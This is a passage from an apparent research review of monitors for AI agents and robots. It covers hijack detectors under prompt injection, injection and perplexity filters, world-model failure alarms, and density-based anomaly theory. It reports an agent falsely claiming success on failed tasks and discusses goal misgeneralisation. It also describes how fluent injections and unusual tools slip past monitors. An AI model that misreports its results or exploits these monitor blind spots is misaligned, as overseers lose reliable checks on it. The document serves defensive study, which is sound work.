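Unlike chat assistants, agents have tools that change, as in the calendar example. Abbasi and colleagues measured how such changes affect detectors of hijacked agents. They trained the detectors on labelled attacks, so none is a surprise-based monitor. The experiments are still relevant because the detectors' scores also become unreliable on inputs their training data don't cover.

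The training data came from AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent runs in five fields, including banking, email and medicine. In many of the runs, instructions planted in a tool's reply take over the agent. One detector is a small recurrent network that reads the names of the tools in the order the agent called them, along with ten summary figures such as the length of the run. It learns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a tool, for each of the 103 tools, and has one spare embedding for any other tool. The researchers set the threshold so the detector flagged 80% of the attacks in its training data.

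They then hid the names of a random share of the tools at test time, so that the detector treated them as unknown, but left the runs themselves unchanged. The sequence detector flagged 4.5% of the harmless runs when all tools were known and 73.7% when none were, and its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674. A simpler detector, a logistic regression on tool counts and the summary figures, went from flagging 19.2% of the harmless runs to flagging 65.7%. A third detector ignored tool names, so hiding them could not affect it. It was the least accurate of the three when all tools were known, but it overtook the regression with tool counts once roughly half of the tool calls involved unknown tools.

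The cause is the spare embedding used for unknown tools. Every tool in the training runs was known, so the network had no examples from which to learn how to treat an unknown one. During training, only weight decay, a routine procedure that shrinks a network's numbers towards zero, changed that embedding. The rest of the network learned to respond to the trained embeddings, so its response to this one is arbitrary. In a related test, the researchers held out a whole field with all its tools. The tool names alone then raised the average score of harmless runs by 6.5 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by almost 700. When they retrained the network from different random starting points, the threshold failed each time, letting through too much in some copies and too little in others.

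To fix this, the researchers replaced each tool name with the unknown marker 20% of the time during training. Unknown tools then appeared in both harmless and hijacked runs, so the network learned to treat them as weak evidence of an attack. False alarms stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of tool coverage, and detection with all tools known was no worse (AUROC 0.943). With no tools known, the AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794, but masking could not replace the information that the names had carried, and the score remained below the 0.830 of the detector that never used tool names.

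A surprise-based monitor could borrow this method by masking some of the tools in its logs. If the monitor learns that an unknown tool follows an ordinary step 20% of the time, any new tool scores only about 2.3 bits of surprise. The calendar tool would no longer cause alarms, but neither would a payment tool that the agent had never used before and that an attacker had told it to call. Detecting such calls is one of the main reasons to have this kind of monitor.

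The researchers found no clear change in accuracy when they tested the detectors on 35 tasks that were absent from training but used the same tools. The detectors' inputs were tool names and summary figures, which are much the same when a new task uses familiar tools. Whether a task is unfamiliar to a monitor therefore depends on the monitor's inputs.

### A new benchmark

In their last experiment, Abbasi and colleagues tested the detectors trained on AgentDrift against AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial language models. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift. None of the detectors did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The regression with tool counts flagged harmless and hijacked runs at nearly the same rate (22.4% and 22.5%). A detector that read the full text of each run raised no alarms.

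Detectors of the same designs could learn the task when trained on other AgentDojo runs, reaching AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996. But some of what they learned had little to do with hijacking. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless training runs and in under 5% of attacked ones, a side effect of how its creators generated the data. In AgentDojo, a fixed rule that looks for five stock attack phrases reaches an AUROC of 0.998. A detector can therefore score very well on one benchmark by learning quirks found only there. The two benchmarks also differ in their tools, tasks and definition of a successful attack, and the experiment cannot show which difference hurt performance.

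One monitor, the language-model judge AlignmentCheck, did transfer. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Nobody had trained it on either benchmark, but its developer, Meta, had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated the result. Part of its advantage comes from understanding tool names. It can infer roughly what a new tool called "send_email" does, whereas the sequence detector treats all new tools alike. When the researchers hid every tool name in AgentDrift, the Llama version's AUROC there fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

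General knowledge helped the judge rank unfamiliar runs, but its false-alarm rate still varied with the setting. The Claude version flagged 3.8% of harmless runs in AgentDojo and 31.3% in AgentDrift. The Llama version flagged 17.3% and 22.1%, enough for false alerts to far outnumber true ones when attacks are rare.

### Filters on the text an agent reads

Many organisations also screen the text that reaches an agent, because a web page or an email can contain planted instructions. Most of these filters are trained classifiers, and they can also mistake harmless text in an unfamiliar format for an attack. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen of them on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a simulation of customer-service agents. Liu replayed the correct tool calls without any attack, so all the outputs were harmless. The filters flagged from none to over 90%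 of them. One, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's outputs, and would have interrupted 69.1% of the tasks. Another, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

Formatting causes some of the false alarms. When Liu removed the field labels from AgentDojo's outputs, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no loss of recall. The training data matter more. Horizon-Labs, a filter trained on text resembling tool outputs, flagged 0.0% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 0.7% on τ-bench. It also caught more of the planted instructions than any other filter on both benchmarks. Training on such text reduced both false alarms and missed instructions, which adjusting a threshold cannot do.

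A perplexity filter is a surprise-based monitor of incoming text. Researchers proposed it against attacks that a program assembles token by token, because early ones looked like gibberish. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's test of such a filter on emails that its assistant retrieves. The filter averages surprisal over short windows, so that a brief burst of gibberish stands out, and flags an email if any window exceeds a threshold. With windows of 20 tokens, it caught 81% of the gibberish attacks without flagging any of the harmless emails. It was of little use against attacks in fluent English. In a test on Gemini 2.0, with the threshold set at 1% false alarms, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

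Shi and colleagues also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics may have naturally high perplexity and cause many false alarms, but they did not measure how many. They set their thresholds on harmless emails, and a false-alarm rate measured on emails is a poor guide to the rate for an agent that mostly reads source code.

A measurement of roughly this effect comes from Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*. They collected malicious requests with attack text appended, and harmless prompts from a multilingual set of questions and a set of general instructions. In their main benchmark, they picked harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. The perplexity of the whole prompt was then useless by design, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.51 on six language models. In a separate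 test with LLaMA-2-7B, they deliberately chose harmless prompts with higher and higher perplexity, up to three times the level of the fluent attacks. They compared a filter that averages surprisal over windows of 15 tokens with one of their own, and retuned both thresholds each time:

| Perplexity of harmless prompts, relative to fluent attacks | Windowed perplexity: false alarms | Windowed perplexity: AUROC | Entropy change: false alarms | Entropy change: AUROC |
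|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 37% | 0.81 | 29% | 0.84 |
| Double | 49% | 0.73 | 20% | 0.89 |
| Triple | 99% | 0.67 | 18% | 0.90 |

The 99% figure overstates the damage because Alshaalan and Rodrigues tuned each threshold to maximise the F1 score. With about as many attacks as harmless prompts, a filter that flags everything has an F1 of 0.65, so once the windowed filter became weak, the threshold with the highest F1 was one that flagged nearly everything. The fall in AUROC from 0.81 to 0.67 is a fairer measure. The effect was milder in their main benchmark, where raising harmless perplexity by the same factor lowered the average AUROC of the best windowed filters on six models only from 0.833 to 0.804.

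Their own filter looks for a lasting change instead of a high level. At each token it takes the entropy of the model's prediction for the next one, and compares it with the median and spread of the entropies over the system prompt (the fixed instructions that an operator places before the user's text). This gives a standardised value $Z_t$, and the filter keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

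$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t)$$

A single odd token adds little to the running total, but a long stretch of raised entropy pushes it over the threshold. According to the paper, harmless prompts with high perplexity keep a fairly steady entropy, while the appended attack shifts it. Most of the benefit comes from the running total. On LLaMA-2-7B, using ordinary surprisal in the same total gave an F1 score of 0.874, compared with 0.818 for entropy in the total and 0.734 for thresholding the surprisal of single tokens. The advantage did not extend to new kinds of attack. When the researchers left one family of attacks out of the tuning and tested on it, their filter's average F1 was 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed filters.

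### How much depends on the choice of score?

For a given kind of harmless novelty, the choice of score can greatly change the false-alarm rate. Feng and colleagues also tested a score based on a model's stated uncertainty, rather than on perplexity or distance. They prompted an instruction-tuned model to state how certain it was about whether a conversation was acceptable, and added its uncertainty to the guard model's score. On the Swahili conversations, this score produced false alarms 1.1% of the time, compared with 98.4% for Mahalanobis distance. Its average recall over the eight sets was 41.2%, which was 2.4 points higher than the guard model alone, whereas Mahalanobis distance had gained 6 points. The improvement was fragile, though, since adding the uncertainty score with the smallest Qwen model lowered recall from 29.3% to 28.3%.

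MOOD tests only one kind of harmless novelty, Swahili conversations, so coping with them doesn't show that perplexity or stated uncertainty is safe to use. A score that ignores one kind of novelty may react strongly to another. Perplexity flagged about one in nine of the Swahili conversations, but it did badly on the prompts that Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose because the prompts had high perplexity. They had left Swahili and Finnish out of that test because the way language models split words in those languages into tokens produced extreme values. So the perplexity of Swahili seems to depend heavily on the model that computes it.

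Unfamiliar work can shift all of a monitor's scores together or change their order. A new threshold restores the monitor if harmless and harmful runs shift by the same amount, but not if they change places. Abbasi and colleagues tested this with a detector that uses a general-purpose sentence encoder to turn the text of each step into numbers, so it can represent tool names it hasn't seen before. When they held out a whole field of work, the detector's false alarms rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three of the five fields. In the other two, banking and email, its recall fell from about 80% to 34.5% and 62.0%. Its AUROC within each new field was still between 0.904 and 0.959, so the scores had shifted but largely kept their order. The sequence detector's AUROC fell to between 0.639 and 0.736, so a new threshold would recover much less of its performance.

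The encoder-based detector's AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.48, about chance, so some of this result may come from text patterns that run through all of AgentDrift. Making the comparison for the surprise scores in MOOD would require harmful conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 examples brought the scores of the harmless Swahili conversations back below the threshold, but it may have lowered the scores of harmful ones too.

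## Does prediction error from a learned world model separate failure from novelty?

When an agent works through a camera or a screen, a monitor can predict what the agent will see next and compare the prediction with what appears. The prediction comes from a world model, a network that has learned from experience how the agent's surroundings change, often in response to the agent's actions. Dubey's monitor, which predicts the numbers describing an agent's next step, works on the same principle.

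Most experiments with these monitors test for failure, which is different from misbehaviour. A surgical robot that drops a needle has failed, whereas an agent that finishes its task and also copies the customer database has misbehaved without failing. Failure is easier to study because a benchmark can check the result. It may also be easier to detect, since a failing agent often repeats itself or leaves objects in odd places, and an agent that achieves its goal does not have to do either.

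### From forecast to alarm

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, built a simple monitor of this kind from DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning method in which the agent practises inside its own world model's predictions. Developers usually discard the world model after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running. At each moment, an encoder compresses the latest observation into a short internal summary. The world model takes this summary and the agent's chosen action and predicts the next summary. It repeats this for 16 steps, sampling the agent's future actions as it goes, and a decoder turns each prediction back into sensor readings. Once the 16 steps have really happened, the monitor averages the gaps between the forecasts $\hat{x}$ and the readings $x$:

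$$e_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left|\hat{x}_{t+i}-x_{t+i}\right|$$

It does the same for the agent's reward. If the error passes a threshold, the system can trigger an emergency stop.

The argument for treating a high error as a warning is that the agent and the world model learned from the same experience, so a situation that the world model predicts badly is probably one that the agent has not practised. Domberg and Schildbach state this as an assumption, and their demonstrations support it only in part. When they raised gravity by half in a simulation, a walking figure kept falling over, and the error rose with each fall. When they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick, the error peaked and then fell back as the aircraft recovered. An alarm would have correctly signalled an unexpected event, but the agent coped with it. The world model's forecasts of vertical speed were also inaccurate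 for the whole flight, probably because the real aircraft climbed more slowly than the simulated one used in training.

A simulated robot arm shows the difficulty more clearly. The model's prediction error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was fetching a ball, as it had learned to do. Later in the same run, while the arm was holding the ball in place, Domberg and Schildbach introduced a fault in its elbow, and the error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have flagged the normal fetching. They report no detection or false-alarm rates, and they caution that model error "does not necessarily imply any dangerous situation or agent misbehavior".

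A high error can also indicate a faulty sensor. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025) added noise to the sensors of simulated vehicles and found that the world model's surprise rose with the amount of noise. They used this to make the agent ignore the sensors that caused the surprise, whereas Domberg and Schildbach treated the same signal as a warning about the agent's competence.

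### Next-screen surprise in a computer-use agent

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on a language-model agent. The agent operates a desktop computer from screenshots, using the mouse and keyboard. It fully solved 290 of 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and failed the other 71. It claimed success at the end of 64 of those 71 tasks, so its own reports were little help in finding the failures.

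In CURA's simple world model, a fixed image network turns each screenshot into 768 numbers. A linear regression, fitted only on successful runs, predicts the next screenshot's numbers from the current ones and a few facts about the step, such as how much the agent has just written. Surprise is one minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and observed numbers, so it is zero when the two point the same way. The regression doesn't use the agent's chosen action, so a new window can be surprising even if it is exactly what the agent's click should have opened.

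Kumar and colleagues first tested how well they could tell failures from successes after the runs had ended. They combined several signals in a classifier, including run length, the number of tokens the agent wrote and how often its reasoning contained phrases such as "not working". Adding each run's largest next-screen surprise raised the AUROC from 0.803 to 0.828. That surprise alone reached 0.741.

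The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The number of output tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.802, which was not significantly different from 0.828 (p = 0.101). The failed runs took 2.4 times as many steps on average, so output length alone helps identify them. The regression was also tested on the same 290 successes it was fitted to, which may have made them look less surprising than new successes would. When Kumar and colleagues refitted everything without the test runs and reselected the signals each time, the AUROC was 0.802.

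Token log-probability, the agent's own surprisal with the sign reversed, predicted nothing beyond what length already did. Kumar and colleagues could examine it more closely in a second agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, because they ran it themselves. The best measure based on log-probabilities separated that agent's false claims of success from true ones with an AUROC of 0.687, and several measures of behaviour did better. In Grotov and Malykh's experiments, a coding agent's own probabilities predicted failed commands quite well, but those were failures of single steps. A task can fail even if every click works, and an agent may be confident of each step in a plan that does not do what the user asked.

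### An alarm during the run

CURA keeps a running total of evidence, of the kind that Alshaalan and Rodrigues used, so that it can raise an alarm before a run ends. At each step it standardises six signals, including next-screen surprise, and sums them into a score $S_t$. It then subtracts 0.5 from this score and adds the result to the total. The subtraction lets the total fall during normal work.

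CURA raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, which Kumar and colleagues set by a statistical test on successful runs. With false alarms limited to 10%, it caught 42.3% of the failures (30 of 71), typically 31 steps before the run ended. It also flagged 6.6% of the successes (19 of 290), so about three in five alarms were correct. At the same limit, an alarm based only on tokens and one based only on steps each caught 34% of the failures. CURA's advantage disappeared at a 5% limit, where it caught 24% of failures in held-out tests and the token alarm caught 27%.

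These results do not show how much next-screen surprise contributes, because CURA's alarm combines it with five other signals. Next-screen surprise is relative to past successes, whereas one of the other signals measures how much each screen differs from earlier screens in the same run. A low value of that signal raises the alarm, because failing runs tend to get stuck. Novelty within a run therefore makes an alarm less likely.

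Failure alarms can be useful even at this level of accuracy if the response is mild. Kumar and colleagues reran 70 of the failed tasks and, when the alarm fired, called in a stronger model that could correct the agent or make it plan again. The alarm fired in 38 reruns, and the agent completed 23 of the tasks. Replacing the planner with the stronger model in all 70 also led to 23 completions. Stopping every flagged run instead, with a threshold tuned to flag 10% of successes, would have cut the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%.

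### Quick failures and unfamiliar agents

CURA worked best when the agent struggled for a long time before failing. It caught 17 of the 28 failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only 2 of 9 in the web browser and none of the 5 in the word processor and media player. The runs it missed were typically short, had little repetition, and ended with the agent confidently claiming success.

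The running total partly explains this, because a short run needs a much higher average score than a long one to trigger the alarm. At the 10% budget, the threshold was 16.97. A run's score $S_t$ would have to average about 2.6 to reach it within eight steps, but only 0.92 to reach it over 40 steps.

The usefulness of the signals also depended on the agent. On UI-TARS, which failed at most of the tasks, adding next-screen surprise and another signal fitted to successful runs to run length lowered the AUROC from 0.784 to 0.768. Kumar and colleagues suggest that 113 successful runs may have been too few to learn what normal work looks like. They also point out that when an agent struggles on most tasks, its screens look odd compared with its rare successes, regardless of what went wrong in a given run.

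Kumar and colleagues also applied the original monitor, unchanged, to runs in which Claude Opus 5 had replaced the planner. The AUROC was 0.717 and the false-alarm rate tripled. This is the closest CURA comes to testing harmless novelty, since a better planner is a welcome change, yet the monitor rated its successful runs as more suspicious. The tasks may have contributed, because the new planner was retrying tasks that the original agent had failed.

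### Robots that succeed in unfamiliar conditions

Robotics researchers have tested the distinction between failure and novelty more directly. Their robots learn by imitating human demonstrations, and their monitors learn from successful runs. The informative test cases are runs where something has changed but the robot still succeeds.

The best detection results come from a study that has no such cases. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on four surgical exercises, such as picking up a needle and holding back tissue. Its world model learns to turn random noise into a plausible view a few frames ahead, given the recent images and the robot's commanded movements. To score a run, the monitor reverses this process and computes the noise that would have produced the view the camera recorded.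 Normal views map to ordinary noise, and abnormal views map to noise far from the centre of the distribution. With a camera on the robot's wrist, this score caught 95.6% of 320 failed runs and flagged 2.5% of 80 successful ones.

Plain prediction error from the same world model caught only 19.7% of the failures and flagged 7.5% of the successes. When thresholds were chosen afterwards to allow 5% false alarms on each task, prediction error caught 29.1% of the failures and the backward score caught 96.9%, so the choice of threshold does not explain the gap. Huang and colleagues suggest that prediction error penalises normal variety, which is a milder form of the noisy-TV problem. The backward score takes the spread of normal outcomes into account.

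All 80 successful runs took place in ordinary conditions, and every run with an unfamiliar starting position, blood on the image or a stray needle was a failure. The monitor flagged all 20 runs in which the needle started in an unfamiliar place, but a detector that reacted only to the starting position would have done the same. There is some evidence that the monitor responds to failure itself, because it caught 87.8% of the 90 failures that happened without any deliberate change to the set-up, compared with 98.7% of the failures that the researchers induced. The monitor has not been tested on a robot that succeeds with blood on the image.

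Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, did include successes in changed conditions. They compared several scores, most of which measure how unusual the current observation is without forecasting the next one. The best score in each setting had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of successes left unflagged) that averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. In simulation, thresholds set on ordinary runs still worked well when the researchers moved a camera up by 10 centimetres during the run.

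The results on real robots were much worse. In one task, a two-armed robot had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after learning with white and grey ones. In another, it had to fold a crumpled towel next to a blue spatula it had never seen. The robot still succeeded in 52% to 76% of these trials, depending on the task and the control method. With thresholds set on ordinary runs, most of the scores did worse and at times flagged nearly every success.

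Xu and colleagues suggest that some of these successes should perhaps count as failures, because the robot often moved slowly or jerkily. Jerky movement may well deserve attention, but the robot met the task's standard for success by cleaning up the spill, and relabelling successful runs as failures after a monitor has flagged them would remove false alarms by definition. Xu and colleagues also tried setting thresholds using successful runs from the new conditions, which generally helped. Like the use of 20 Swahili examples in MOOD, this remedy requires someone to have already collected harmless cases of the new kind.

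### Requiring two warning signs

Unfamiliar surroundings matter less if the robot can still handle them. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore built FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if both the observations are unfamiliar and the robot's actions are uncertain.

FIPER measures unfamiliarity by training one network to imitate the outputs of another, fixed network with random weights, using only observations from successful runs. The imitation is good on familiar observations and tends to be poor on new ones. To measure uncertainty, FIPER has the robot's control program generate many plans for the same moment and calculates the entropy of the arm positions they would lead to. The entropy stays fairly low if every plan moves the arm toward an object from either the left or the right, and is high if the plans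 scatter. FIPER adds up each score over recent steps and compares each total with its own threshold.

Römer and colleagues tested it on two real robot tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. All 20 test runs of each task began in unfamiliar conditions, and the robot succeeded in about half of the rope runs and two-thirds of the chair runs. Every success that a monitor flagged was therefore a false alarm over harmless novelty:

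| What the monitor uses | Rope: failures caught | Rope: successes flagged | Chair: failures caught | Chair: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from clusters of familiar observations | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues' main score | 54% | 24% | 100% | 17% |
| Unfamiliar observations (FIPER's first score) | 77% | 33% | 98% | 39% |
| Uncertain actions (FIPER's second score) | 100% | 36% | 100% | 40% |
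| Both of FIPER's scores together | 100% | 30% | 100% | 7% |

In the chair task, requiring both signs cut false alarms from about 40% to 7% and still caught every failure. In the rope task it hardly helped, and FIPER flagged 30% of the successes. Each task had only 10 to 14 successful runs, so a single run changes the false-alarm rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The figures are averages over several thresholds, set for nominal false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%.

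The same trade-off appeared across all five tasks in the study, three of them simulated. FIPER caught 92% of failures and flagged 35% of successes. With the same type of threshold, an alarm triggered by either of the two signs caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

Unfamiliar input may become a weaker sign of failure as robots learn from more varied data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) argue that for control programs trained on large collections of robot tasks, a change in the input does not by itself reliably predict failure. They train several copies of the program and measure how much the copies' actions differ. This detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. Their score measures whether the robot has learned what to do in a situation, which is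 more useful for predicting failure than whether the monitor has seen the situation before.

### A competent agent with the wrong goal

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal competently and with certainty. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions. Suppose a household robot trained in homes where the laundry basket always stood by the door, and learned to take clothes to the door. In a home with the basket by the window, it carries the clothes smoothly to the door and drops them on the floor.

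None of the experiments above included an agent of this kind, so these predictions are inferred from how the scores work. Domberg and Schildbach's world model samples future actions from the agent itself, so its forecast would already include the walk to the door, and the error would probably stay small for most of the run. A detector of unfamiliar observations might react to the basket's new position, but it would react in the same way to a robot that had learned the right goal and was heading for the window. FIPER would be even less likely to raise an alarm, because it requires uncertain actions and this robot's actions would not be uncertain.

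The error in predicted reward is more promising, because the world model would predict a reward when the clothes reach the door and the robot would receive none. But someone would have to measure in each home whether the clothes had landed in the basket, and that measurement would be enough to check the result without a world model.

Kumar and colleagues describe a real case that would look much the same to a monitor, although the cause was a mistaken belief about what the task required. Their agent planned edits to a document and carried them out correctly, but the plan was based on wrong assumptions about style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. When they gave the same agent the right content, it scored 0.99. Nothing irregular in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. They propose separately checking the plan to distinguish edits backed by evidence from those based only on the agent's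 beliefs.

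## Can abnormal behaviour look normal, and would a better model prevent it?

A robot that confidently carries laundry to the wrong place would probably get a low surprise score. Image researchers have found a more extreme version of this problem, in which a model scores abnormal inputs as more normal than its training data. Since 2018 they have argued about why this happens and whether a better model would prevent it. Some of their explanations apply to any probability model, including one that scores an agent's log, while others depend on the geometry of images.

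### House numbers and photographs

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, so researchers expected to detect unfamiliar inputs by the low likelihood it gives them. Likelihood is the probability density the model gives to an input, and a high likelihood means a low surprisal. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested this expectation with Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a network that turns data into simple random noise through reversible steps, which lets researchers compute its likelihoods exactly.

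"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" trained Glow, an image model, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. It measured surprisal in bits per dimension, which is the surprisal of an image divided by the 3,072 numbers that make it up. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers only 2.39, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. A monitor with a threshold on surprisal would therefore have flagged the CIFAR-10 photographs before the house numbers.

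A model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned lower surprisal to handwritten digits (1.83 bits) than to clothing (2.96), and two other types of generative model showed the same pattern. However, a model trained on house numbers correctly assigned higher surprisal to CIFAR-10 photographs. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference, and stopping the training earlier would not have helped either. Images of a single colour had the lowest surprisal of all, at 0.59 bits.

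Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around that average. A one-dimensional case shows why this matters. If a model is a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and new data have the same mean but variance $s^2$, their average surprisal is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

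The first term is the same for any data, and the second shrinks as the new data cluster more tightly around the centre. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar approximate formula for a restricted type of flow, which predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network's weights are. As the formula also implies, the likelihood rose when they reduced the variance by making images greyer.

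This part of the explanation applies beyond images. Suppose a monitor has learned the exact distribution of several independent, normally distributed measurements of an agent's work. A misbehaving agent has the same averages but half the standard deviation, perhaps because it follows a fixed script. The monitor's AUROC is 0.30 with one measurement and 0.02 with ten, so with ten it almost always rates the misbehaving agent as more normal than a well-behaved one. A reviewer who saw many runs could notice that they vary too little, but a monitor that flags only high surprisal would miss this.

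A loop in an agent's log is the nearest equivalent of a uniform image. A language model easily predicts the tenth copy of a command, so the log of an agent stuck repeating itself would have low surprisal per token. A monitor needs a separate signal to catch this, and Kumar and colleagues' monitor has one.

### High density with little probability

A second puzzle is that the model assigns house numbers such high likelihoods but generates only images that resemble its training data. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by distinguishing density from probability. The probability that a model assigns to a region is roughly the density there times the region's volume, so a region that is thin enough can have a very high density and almost no probability.

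They illustrate this with a model in three dimensions that is a mixture of two normal distributions. One is shaped like a sheet, with a spread of $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny spread of $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other is shaped like a wire, with a spread of $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two. The model draws from the wire with a very small probability $\delta$. At the centre of each shape,

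$$\frac{\text{density of the wire}}{\text{density of the sheet}} \approx \frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, $\delta$ is one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is one in ten million. The wire is then ten times as dense as the sheet, although only one sample in a million comes from it. According to Kamkari and colleagues, simple images such as house numbers lie on something like the wire. They can vary in fewer ways than photographs of animals, so they take up fewer dimensions.

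This suggests a test with two thresholds. The detector first flags an input if its likelihood is low. If the likelihood is high, the detector estimates the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the input could change and still lie in a region that the model considers likely. It flags the input if this number is low. For a flow, the estimate comes from counting the directions in which a small change to the noise noticeably changes the image. These are some of the AUROCs for flows:

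| Trained on | Tested against | Likelihood alone | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Digits (MNIST) | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The improvement on house numbers and digits is strong evidence for the geometric explanation, because the detector uses only the model that failed before. The result for faces is much weaker, so low dimension does not explain every inversion. Kamkari and colleagues' AUROC figures also somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and the AUROC uses the best pair for each rate. A builder without abnormal examples would not know which pair that was.

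For agents, this explanation is mostly an analogy. Kamkari and colleagues' estimators work for flows and diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Unlike an image, a sequence of tool calls cannot change by a tiny amount in some direction. Asking how many other runs would have looked equally normal might be useful for agents, but it would need a different measurement.

### Would a perfect model help?

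Kamkari and colleagues doubt that poor fit is the main reason models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The case for poor fit is that a model with the true distribution of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers no probability. But a flow trained on clothing gave its own generated images lower likelihoods than it gave handwritten digits. A model fits its own output perfectly by definition, so poor fit cannot explain the result in that comparison.

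However, they think it very plausible that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. If that is right, the true distribution of CIFAR-10 gives SVHN's house numbers a density of zero, and a perfect model of it would detect every one. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, are sceptical, because even slight, normally distributed noise in the pixels makes every image possible under both distributions, though some become extraordinarily improbable. In that case, a perfect model would give house numbers some density, and whether they stood out would depend partly on the entropy of the two sets.

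For an agent monitor, the disagreement is about whether a normal agent would ever produce a given log. In the earlier example, a normal agent would produce the log of the salary query.

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument would apply even if researchers had unlimited data. They start from the principle that an event is either anomalous or not, however someone chooses to record it. If two records contain the same information, a sound detector should reach the same verdict on both. Density does not meet this requirement. If $z = f(x)$ is a reversible change of scale, the density on the new scale is

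$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Density falls where the new scale stretches values apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Suppose a monitor records how long each tool call takes, and that durations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one second, so that $p_X(x) = e^{-x}$. An engineer could store the duration in seconds, as a logarithm, or as a percentile:

| Duration | Density in seconds | Density on a log scale | Density as a percentile |
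|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 second | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 0.007 | 0.034 | 1 |

When duration is measured in seconds, the five-second call is the strangest of the three and the near-instant call is the most normal. On the log scale, the near-instant call is the strangest. The calls are the same, and the monitor uses the true distribution in both cases.

The last column is Le Lan and Dinh's most striking case. The percentile is the cumulative distribution function, $F(x)$, which gives the probability of a value no greater than $x$. Its slope at each point is the density $p_X(x)$, so the formula divides $p_X(x)$ by itself and the result is always 1. Every duration now has the same density, so a density threshold cannot distinguish abnormal durations from normal ones. The same construction extends to several variables. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a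 suitable change of scale can give the points almost any chosen densities. In two or more dimensions, it can swap the densities of a normal point and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

These proofs show that density alone does not guarantee that a monitor will detect anomalies, but they do not show that density-based monitors usually fail. Few engineers would choose a scale to hide anomalies, though they routinely take the logarithm of a duration, which can change the order of the scores. Encoding text as numbers with a neural network can also change the order. Changing the units of a measurement does not, because it divides every density by the same number, and it leaves Mahalanobis distance unchanged too. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a builder has to state what makes an event anomalous and choose the representation to match.

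### Text and tool calls

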